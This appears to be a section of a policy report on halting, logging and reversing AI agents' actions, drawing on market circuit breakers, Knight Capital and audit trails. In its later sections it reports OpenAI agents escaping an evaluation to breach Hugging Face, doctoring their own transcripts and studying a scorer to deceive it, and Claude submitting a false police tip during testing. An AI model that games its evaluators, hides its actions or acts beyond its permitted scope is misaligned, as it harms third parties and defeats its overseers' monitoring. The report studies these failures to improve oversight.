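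An office that needs to charge a fee could make each person's first two requests free and charge £5 for each additional one. A household with one request would pay nothing. Someone who sent 10,000 requests under one name would pay almost £50,000, but the office would have to stop them from spreading the requests across 5,000 names, which would make them all free.

This would not deter a company that acts for 10,000 real clients, since each client's first request would be free. The Netherlands dealt with such companies in objections to property valuations by stopping middlemen from collecting fees on certain types of request. Homeowners can still object, but companies have less to gain from objecting in bulk.

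## Stopping automated activity before losses spread

A cap slows a faulty agent but doesn't stop it. The agent that paid last month's invoices again would have kept paying them at whatever rate the bank allowed until somebody stepped in. Securities markets have the longest experience with this problem, because trading software has worked at machine speed for decades. Brokers now check orders before sending them, and exchanges pause trading when prices move too fast. Both brokers and exchanges can cut off a firm whose software has gone wrong. Some markets have also changed their rules to reduce the advantage of being fastest. Regulators have published detailed accounts of what happened when these controls failed or didn't exist.

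### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Investors reach US stock exchanges through brokers. Under the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, each broker is responsible for controlling the risks of everything it sends to the market, even if a customer's own software chose the trade. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) lists the main requirements:

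- The broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- They must block orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
- The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The building firm's bank had no equivalent of the first two. It compared each payment with the clerk's £10,000 limit, but it didn't limit the morning's total or check for repeats. A rule that held any payment matching one from the past 60 days would have caught the first of the 200 duplicates. It would also have held the firm's monthly rent until somebody approved it, so the firm would need a list of payments that are supposed to repeat.

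### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges until it had filled the original order. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the code that counted the shares already traded, without retesting the old function.

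When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

That is about $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited Knight's loss to about $50 million. The actual saving could have been larger or smaller, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares.

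Automatic limits could have worked much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had never connected it to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the software almost immediately. Even a limit of $500 million would have stopped it in under three and a half minutes.

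Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Starting at 8.01 that morning, before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

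Knight's staff left the router running while they looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and the same fault then appeared on those servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The lesson for anyone running AI agents is to stop a faulty system before looking for the cause.

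Knight had reviewed its controls, but mainly to list them and confirm that they worked as intended. Nobody had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and it fixed only that system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The rule had applied for a year before the failure, so a legal duty to have controls did not ensure that they worked.

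### The flash crash of 2010

Knight's router was faulty, but most of the programs involved in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 worked as their owners had designed them to. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

Share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had used a mix of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five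 hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them again. With few other buyers, they began trading the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All of these trades counted toward volume, and because the fund's program sold at 9% of volume, another 27,000 contracts traded would lead it to sell about 2,400 more.

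The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2.51.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had started in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that people could check whether the data was right and how much the firm stood to lose. Pausing made sense for each firm, but many paused at once, and a significant number then withdrew from the market. With hardly any buyers left for some shares, a few sold for a penny, while others changed hands at $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes that market makers never expected anybody to accept. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

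Halts that covered only one exchange didn't help much either. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, says the New York Stock Exchange switched some shares to a slower mode, and traders' orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Some of those shares kept falling while the E-Mini was already rising.

The five-second pause applied to everybody trading the E-Mini, which probably explains why it worked better than the firms' separate pauses. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing suggests it did. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used account-level trading records to conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. They recommend more use of short pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading, rather than taxes or fees on fast trading, because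 they expect traders to pass those costs on to everyone else.

Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of that afternoon. The US has since built a Consolidated Audit Trail that records orders across its markets.

### Price bands and trading pauses

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. In June 2010 the SEC approved one that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes after a sharp price move. In May 2012 it approved a more elaborate version, "limit up-limit down", which exchanges began introducing in April 2013.

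Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes. During most of the day, the system works like this:

1. Exchanges refuse any trade more than 5% away from that average, so nobody can buy or sell below $95 or above $105.
2. If the market gets stuck at one of these limits, traders have 15 seconds to complete or withdraw the orders there.
3. If it is still stuck after that, every US trading venue stops trading the shares for at least five minutes.
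4. The main exchange then restarts trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at one price.

The bands are wider for smaller companies, and wider still near the start and end of the trading day. The 15-second wait prevents many unnecessary halts. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) found that prices left most limit states within 15 seconds.

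Moise and Flaherty, then economists at the SEC, also compared the new system with the simpler pauses it replaced. Trading paused less often than before in large companies' shares and more often in smaller companies' shares. The new system was also meant to reduce obviously mistaken trades. The economists estimated these by counting the trades that exchanges cancelled, and found no overall reduction. Cancellations fell at first, but they also fell for smaller companies' shares, which the price bands didn't yet cover. Once the bands covered all shares, cancellations were higher than under the old pauses.

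After a pause, prices tended to return to their previous range. The pause may have given buyers time to come back, but prices might also have recovered without it. The comparison can't separate these explanations because no similar group of shares kept trading.

### 24 August 2015

The new system had its hardest early test on Monday 24 August 2015, when US share prices dropped sharply at the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of assets but trade like a single share.

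Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined why some funds paused and others didn't. In their sample of 926 ETFs, 231 paused. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than the quarter with the smallest. The quarter whose prices followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times more likely to pause than the quarter that followed it least, perhaps because investors in a hurry to sell American shares chose those funds.

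Some of the safeguards interfered with each other. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, partly because people there help to set opening prices on volatile days. Until those shares opened, funds that held them were harder to value. Late openings can't explain all of the price swings, since a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung widely even though all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, one exchange also limited how far a fund's price could move when trading restarted. This slowed the recovery of funds that had fallen too far and led to further delays.

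A separate circuit breaker covers the whole US stock market. According to JD Supra, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% and again if it falls 13%, and ends for the day if it falls 20%. The first two halts apply only before 3.25 pm. On 24 August 2015, the largest fund that follows the index fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, so the breaker didn't trip. The likely reason for the gap, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), is that the index was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't yet opened in New York.

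Knight's slow screen had the same weakness. A firm that wants to halt an AI agent automatically should therefore count payments at its gateway as they go out rather than wait for the bank's statement.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The Trade reported that the breaker tripped on its first day, Monday 4 January. On Thursday the market closed for the day about half an hour after opening, with 15 minutes of that time taken up by the pause, and regulators suspended the breaker that night.

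A common explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts and so push the price towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this. When the price in the model nears the threshold, traders want to hold fewer shares because they might soon be unable to sell them. The price therefore falls further and swings more, and is more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without a breaker.

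China's thresholds were unusually close together. Once trading resumed after the halt at 5%, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end it for the day, and on both days the market fell that far within minutes. The American thresholds for the first and second halts are six points apart. US trading halted after a 7% fall on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them.

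This fits the magnet effect but doesn't prove it. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Two days of trading are too few to separate these causes. Still, anyone designing a circuit breaker should consider what people will do when they expect it to trigger. An agent that learns its permission is about to be suspended might likewise hurry to finish its payments, so a firm has some reason not to tell its agents how close they are to a limit.

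### Cutting off one firm

A kill switch stops one system, or all the activity of one actor, on command. A trading firm can use one to cancel all its open orders and prevent new ones. Since 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have one.

A kill switch doesn't undo what has already happened. If somebody at Knight had used one after five minutes, the firm would still have had to deal with the positions it had built up by then. The switch also needs somebody with permission to use it. With losses of $10 million a minute, a ten-minute discussion about whether to stop the router would have cost about $100 million. A firm should therefore decide in advance who can press the switch, and promise not to punish them for a reasonable false alarm.

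Firms have little reason to publicise a kill switch that worked, so most of the public evidence comes from failures. The flash crash shows that kill switches can also do harm when many firms use them at once.

### Making speed worth less

A trader can profit from being a few millionths of a second ahead. If the price of a share rises on one exchange, the fastest trader can buy it at the old price on another before anyone updates the quote there. Whoever offered the old price loses money and makes up for it by offering everybody slightly worse prices in future.

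Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only who won, so the researchers obtained the messages traders sent to the exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel an order. For shares in the largest companies, there was about one race a minute. Races made up about 20% of trading volume and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

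The average race was worth very little, but the total was large. The researchers estimated that races cost investors about 0.005% of all trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They put the worldwide total for shares at around $5 billion a year and estimated that ending the races would reduce the market's cost of trading by 17%. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, and nobody has observed the 17% saving in practice.

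One remedy is a speed bump, a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through a long coil of cable. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain orders before a faster trader can take advantage of an old price.

The other is a batch auction. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. Arriving first within that period gives an order no advantage, so traders have to compete on price.

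There is some evidence that slowing the fastest traders helps the rest. Some firms send data between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is faster than cable but fails in heavy rain. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that trading costs fell when rain disrupted these links. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of exchanges, because traders can't choose when it rains. But it is little evidence that slowing traders prevents crashes, because an order to sell regardless of price is dangerous even when trading is slower.

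Races can matter outside finance too. When concert tickets go on sale, the fastest agents could take them all before a person can load the page. The seller could instead collect orders for ten minutes and then draw lots. Like a cap on requests, the draw would be fair only if people couldn't enter under false names.

### AI agents that trade

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of new safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She proposed this as a subject for research and didn't specify what would trigger a halt. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

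Her concern is that agents built on similar models might all sell at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. If every pair of forecasters has errors with the same correlation, ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that *n* of them are worth is

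n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If ten forecasters are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, that implies a correlation of about 0.68 between them. At that level, even 1,000 forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones. A market with a thousand AI traders could therefore have very little variety of opinion.

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Prices moved closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI agents rose, because the agents recognised when the price was wrong and traded to correct it. But random traders are easy to outperform, and real traders rarely know an asset's true value. If the agents had shared a wrong estimate, they would presumably have pushed the price towards that estimate instead.

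*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* fed actual decisions by AI models into a simulated market to find how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. It also tested the controls that market rules require, and found that none of the AI trading designs it rated included them. These were academic designs, and a regulated firm would have to add the controls before using one. But *Agentic Trading*, a survey published in May 2026, found no studies of how large numbers of such agents affect a market.

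The Bank of England is working on the same problem with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Their *Project Logos* (2026) places AI agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The BIS says the project's aims include comparing the agents with simpler rule-based programs, finding out what makes the agents act alike and testing ways to change their behaviour. The project started in June and is still under way. Its results could help regulators choose between halting a market and requiring more variety among the agents in it.

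### Stopping agents outside the markets

Banks, AI companies and academics discussed kill switches at a February 2026 meeting of a group that advises the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members worried that shutting down one system could impede payments across the financial system. Members also noted that agents leave less time to decide whether to use a kill switch. Some questioned whether AI poses new risks compared with older trading algorithms, while others noted that AI is less predictable and can operate on a larger scale.

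The building firm has a small version of the first problem. If its agent pays invoices through the clerk's login, the quickest way to stop the agent is to cancel that login, but that also stops the clerk from paying wages. This is another reason to give the agent its own credential. Before relying on a kill switch, a firm should list what else it would stop.

Markets also have advantages that most other settings lack. Shares trade on a small number of exchanges that follow common rules, and every order comes through a registered member. Prices provide a constant measure of whether something is wrong.

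| | Share trading | A firm's payments | Complaints to a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a halt can apply | Exchanges with common rules | The firm's gateway or bank | Each website, inbox and post room separately |
| What software can measure | Prices and volumes | Amounts, payees and repeats | Numbers and length, but not merit |
| Whom to cut off | A registered member | The agent, if it has its own credential | Often unknown |
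| What a halt costs | Delayed trades | Late bills or wages | Missed deadlines and unheard complaints |

Payments resemble trading much more than complaints do. The building firm's gateway could have a circuit breaker that trips on the third payment matching an invoice the firm has already paid. At one £4,000 payment every two seconds, the agent would have sent £12,000 in about six seconds, instead of £800,000 in seven minutes.

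The firm also has to choose thresholds that don't trip too often, or staff will start to override them. Suppose the gateway checks for unusual activity once a minute during an eight-hour day, and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The firm would then get one about every 21 working days, which most offices could tolerate. At one in 1,000, it would get one about every two days. The firm can estimate the false alarm rate by running a proposed threshold on last year's payments. It can reduce the rate by waiting a few seconds to see whether the problem clears, as the stock exchanges do.

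A council can't easily pause complaints, because the people sending them may have deadlines to meet. It could keep accepting complaints and record when each arrived, but delay automatic action on a suspicious batch until somebody has checked a sample. This would protect the council's money and records, though staff would still have to work through the queue.

Restarting also needs a plan. If an agent keeps preparing payments during a halt and the gateway then releases them all at once, the firm could repeat the original mistake in a few seconds. Stock exchanges restart with an auction, but the building firm has no market to auction in. It could recheck the waiting payments, release ten, and wait for the clerk to confirm those before letting the agent return to full speed.

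## Keeping records and reversing mistakes

A circuit breaker that trips on the third duplicate payment still leaves the building firm £12,000 short. To get the money back, the firm has to work out which payments were wrong and what led the agent to make them. It also needs a way to reverse them.

### What to record

The bank's audit trail for the 200 duplicate payments can't show whether an agent sent them or what the agent had read. An entry like the one below would record both. This example uses invented reference numbers and is for the £1,200 payment that a director asked the agent to make to the timber merchant.

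| Field | Sample entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The building firm, on director 14's instruction | Who is responsible? |
| Agent copy and version | Invoice agent, copy 3, configuration 2.6, with the model's version | Could the same fault exist elsewhere? |
| Authority | Permission P-5521: one payment of up to £1,200 to the timber merchant | Did the agent have permission? |
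| Input | The director's message, invoice 881, order 640, delivery note 702 | What did the agent have to go on? |
| Action | Pay £1,200 to the merchant's account | What did it try to do? |
| Result | Accepted by the bank, reference B-90233 | Did the payment happen? |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09.14.06 | What came before and after? |
| Approver | None; rule 7 allows matched invoices under £5,000 | Who could have stopped it? |

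The input is the easiest field to leave out of a record and often the most useful. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether the agent misread a genuine invoice or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted. Running the agent again may not show which happened, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

The firm's gateway should write these entries, because an agent may have reasons to change them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents altered transcripts of their own earlier actions to hide what they expected an automated scorer to treat as cheating. The gateway should also record refused requests. If an agent tries 40 times to pay an unknown account, the firm needs to know, even though no money moved.

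An agent's records are cheap to store, but finding the entries that matter is much harder. An agent that makes a payment every two seconds for eight hours produces 14,400 entries. At five kilobytes each, they take up 72 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes in a working year, which would fit on a phone.

### Linking each entry to the one before

A log is weak evidence in a dispute if its owner could have rewritten it. Hash chaining makes rewriting easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a digest, and changing the text almost always changes the digest. In a hash chain, each entry's digest also depends on the digest before it:

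digest of entry n = H(contents of entry n, digest of entry n − 1),

where H is the hash function. Here is a toy version that a reader can check by hand. Start from zero. For each payment, multiply the previous digest by three, add the payment in pounds and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Payment | Original digest | Digest if entry 2 becomes £1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £815 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | £1,200 | 45 | 95 |
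| 3 | £330 | 65 | 15 |

Anyone who changes the second payment also has to replace its digest, and then the digest of every later entry. If they miss one, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The toy version is easy to fool, since £1,300 gives the same digest as £1,200. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are far too long for anyone to match by trial and error.

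Someone who controls the whole log can still hide a change by recalculating every digest after it. They can also delete the last 20 entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. The remedy for both is to give someone else a copy of the latest digest. If the building firm emails it to its accountant every hour, the firm can't change or remove any entry older than the last email without contradicting the accountant's copy. Entries made since then can still be changed or deleted without detection, and at full speed there could be 1,800 of them.

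A hash chain also can't reveal an event that never entered it. In November 2025, a wrong setting caused one of OpenAI's services to stop recording customers' administrative changes, such as the creation of API keys. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the gap lasted until a customer noticed it in February 2026. Engineers deployed a fix less than two and a half hours after opening the incident, but the details of who had made each change were permanently lost. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of entries.

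The building firm could catch such a gap by comparing its log with the bank's statement every night. If the statement lists 212 payments and the log has 200, 12 went unrecorded.

Chaining can also make it harder to delete personal data, since removing a name from an old entry breaks every link after it. The firm can avoid this by storing documents separately and putting only their digests in the chain. It should add a random number to each document before hashing it, so nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses. The firm can later delete the document and the random number and still verify the chain.

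### Matching records from different organisations

Usually, no single organisation has all the records needed to explain a mistake. Suppose a firm's agent pays a fraudster who emailed the firm false bank details. The firm's log contains the email, the agent's supplier has the model's output, and the receiving bank knows who opened the account, so an investigator has to match records from all three.

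Times and amounts are not enough to match the firm's payment records with the bank's. If the firm's clock is ten seconds ahead of the bank's and the agent makes a payment every two seconds, an investigator could match a payment to the wrong entry, especially if several were for the same amount. It is better to give each task a reference number at the start and have every organisation record it. The agent can't guarantee that other organisations will do so, so the firm should ask for this in its contracts.

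The largest attempt to combine records is the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers orders and trades in American shares and options. Before it existed, exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, which was one reason regulators needed almost five months to explain the flash crash. The SEC ordered the exchanges to plan a joint system in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash.

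Brokers and exchanges must report each step in an order's life, including changes and cancellations, by the following morning. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) then links the steps, even if the order passed through several firms. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 thousandths of a second of official time, and exchanges within 100 millionths. Because the reports arrive the next day, CAT can help regulators explain a crash but not stop one.

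Regulators use CAT to look for manipulation that spreads across several brokers and to reconstruct unusual trading. In 2021 SEC staff used it to study the surge in shares of the video game retailer GameStop. They found that the number of accounts trading the shares in a day had risen from about 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on the 27th, which would have been hard to count before CAT. But they published their report in October, almost nine months after the surge, so it took longer than the report on the flash crash. The two reports covered different questions, so comparing them reveals little about CAT's effect on speed, but it doesn't support the idea that central records lead to quick answers.

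By 2024 CAT's budget had reached about $250 million a year, far more than the SEC expected when it approved the plan. Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement, partly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers.

The privacy dispute is about how much regulators should know about people they don't suspect of wrongdoing. The original plan was to collect investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped social security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, but critics still objected to a single database that linked named people to all their trades. Some investors sued in 2024, arguing that the database amounted to an unconstitutional search. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting most individuals' names,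 addresses and birth years.

Regulators can still see that one unnamed customer traded through several brokers. They can ask a broker for the name, much as a merchant could ask a registry to name an agent's principal. Leaving out names makes a leak less damaging but adds a step to investigations. A similar database of everything AI agents do would be even more sensitive, because it would include medical appointments and private messages as well as purchases. For most purposes, it would be safer for each organisation to keep its own log and share entries about a particular incident.

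### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems (Bauer Group, *Record-Keeping*).

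The duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EU AI Act's *Article 12* lists the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because these dates no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. The standards are late, and by October 2026 European standards bodies had published only one of those planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Most systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

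An agent that scores loan applicants would fall under these rules, but one that pays a building firm's invoices probably would not. The Act also specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, so a high-risk agent's log could comply without the full entry shown above. Six months is also short, because an auditor may not look at a payment until the following year, and in England a supplier generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. The building firm should keep its payment records for at least six years.

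### Tracing an action and noticing it

Two incidents from July 2026 show why an organisation needs more than a good log. When Hugging Face was attacked, it noticed the harm but couldn't trace it. In the other incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police had a record of the tip but didn't know it was there.

| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
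|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 11–13 July | 18 July |
| Target noticed | By 16 July | Only when Anthropic told them |
| AI company found out | 20 July | 28 September |
| Target learned who was responsible | About 20 July | 7 October |

Hugging Face contained the breach but at first had no idea where it came from, its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC in an interview carried by KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*. OpenAI had the records that could have shown the source, but didn't know it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini reports that an internal tool raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July.

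OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Another alert followed on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an outside researcher found in September that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

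The volume of data was part of the difficulty. OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up, people familiar with its practices told Satter, Seetharaman and Cai in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The company had also left out some of the monitoring it uses for public models. It believes this monitoring would probably have flagged the agents sooner, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

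OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, CyberScoop reports. An alert that fast would have been useful here, since IANS quotes an estimate that the agents took just under 13 hours to go from one compromised machine to administrative access across several clusters. But it would be far too slow for the building firm, whose agent could make 900 payments of £4,000 in 30 minutes, a total of £3.6 million, if the bank allowed it.

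The Philadelphia case began as a harmless exercise in which Claude made up example tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Claude's false tip generated an email that went to a spam folder, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay unacceptable. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's records once they knew what to look for.

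Anthropic described the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It had already been searching its records for other problems. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and the same day it found signs that Claude may have reached the internet. The earliest incident it eventually confirmed dated from April. The July review covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*).

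In all of these cases, investigators got answers fairly soon after they started looking, which is some evidence that logs help with tracing. The records were also useful for understanding the agents' motives. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 agent transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. Without the transcripts, people would probably still believe that the agents were looking for the answers.

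There is much less evidence that logs reduce harm. Nobody seems to have compared similar incidents with and without good records, and such a comparison would be difficult because companies that keep good logs probably also have better security staff. OpenAI admitted that early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but it made that judgement in hindsight. An organisation can get better evidence by running drills in which it plants a harmless error, such as a £1 payment to the wrong internal account, and times how long staff take to notice, trace and reverse it. If only some teams have the new log, the difference in times between teams with and without it would give a rough measure of how much the log helps.

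### Reporting incidents to others

Outsiders are often the first to notice a problem with an agent, so they need somewhere to report it. Chan and colleagues propose incident reporting systems that collect reports from people and other agents, filter out the worthless ones, and analyse and respond to the rest. These systems would be most useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no AI company or cloud provider can monitor them. The timber merchant might be the only one to see that such an agent was sending false orders.

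Companies may hesitate to report their own failures because doing so could damage their reputation. Aviation deals with this by keeping some reports confidential, so that the whole industry can learn from a near miss. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting for agents too, though they expect holding anyone accountable will take some government involvement. A report about an anonymous agent may also be impossible to follow up, which gives people another reason to prefer agents with an ID.

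Agents can flood a reporting system as easily as any other public service. The Philadelphia website was a place to report information, and Claude's tip read as if a cautious witness had written it. Requiring a verified identity would deter false reports, but also some real witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies also regularly publish a "model deployment card" describing how their models behave in use, including escape attempts and cheating on tasks. Companies already hold most of this data. A quarterly card covering July would appear in October at the earliest, which is too late to help the people affected by a July incident but soon enough to show whether that type of incident is becoming more common.

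### Holding an action before it takes effect

Mistakes are easiest to reverse before they take effect. Under delayed settlement, an agent gives its instructions immediately, but the money moves later. If the building firm holds its agent's payments until 12.30, the manager can again catch the error at the noon check, because all 200 duplicate payments are still pending. The firm keeps most of the agent's benefit, since the clerk still doesn't have to type in 200 payments.

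At 5% a year, holding £800,000 for three and a half hours costs about £16 in interest, and holding it for a day costs about £110. Other costs of delay can be much larger. If the merchant won't release timber until the money arrives, four builders at £20 an hour could lose a day's work, which costs £640. Employees whose wages arrive late may miss their rent. The firm could therefore release ordinary payments immediately and hold only those that go to new payees or resemble an earlier payment.

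UK banks can also hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This wouldn't cover a faulty agent that pays an honest supplier twice, because no fraud is involved, so the firm using the agent would have to set up its own hold.

Staged changes do for records what delayed settlement does for money. Suppose a council wants an agent to correct 10,000 council tax records. It could save the old values, let the agent change 100 records chosen at random, and have staff check those before it continues. If the agent gets a proportion *p* of records wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one error is

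1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent gets one record in 50 wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including an error. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the chance is only about 10%. Staging therefore protects best against common faults, and the council still needs the old values to undo rare ones.

### Undoing an action afterwards

Once an action has taken effect, the usual remedy is a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. A shop that charges a customer twice refunds the extra charge, and both the charge and the refund stay on the record. For a job with several steps, the agent needs a way to undo each step. If it books a hotel and a flight and then can't find a hire car, it has to cancel both bookings, and either cancellation could cost money or fail.

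An agent can reduce the loss by leaving the steps it can't reverse until last. Suppose the flight costs £300 with no refund, the hotel is refundable, and there is a 10% chance that no car is available. If the agent buys the flight first, it wastes £30 on average. If it reserves the car and hotel before buying the flight, it wastes nothing.

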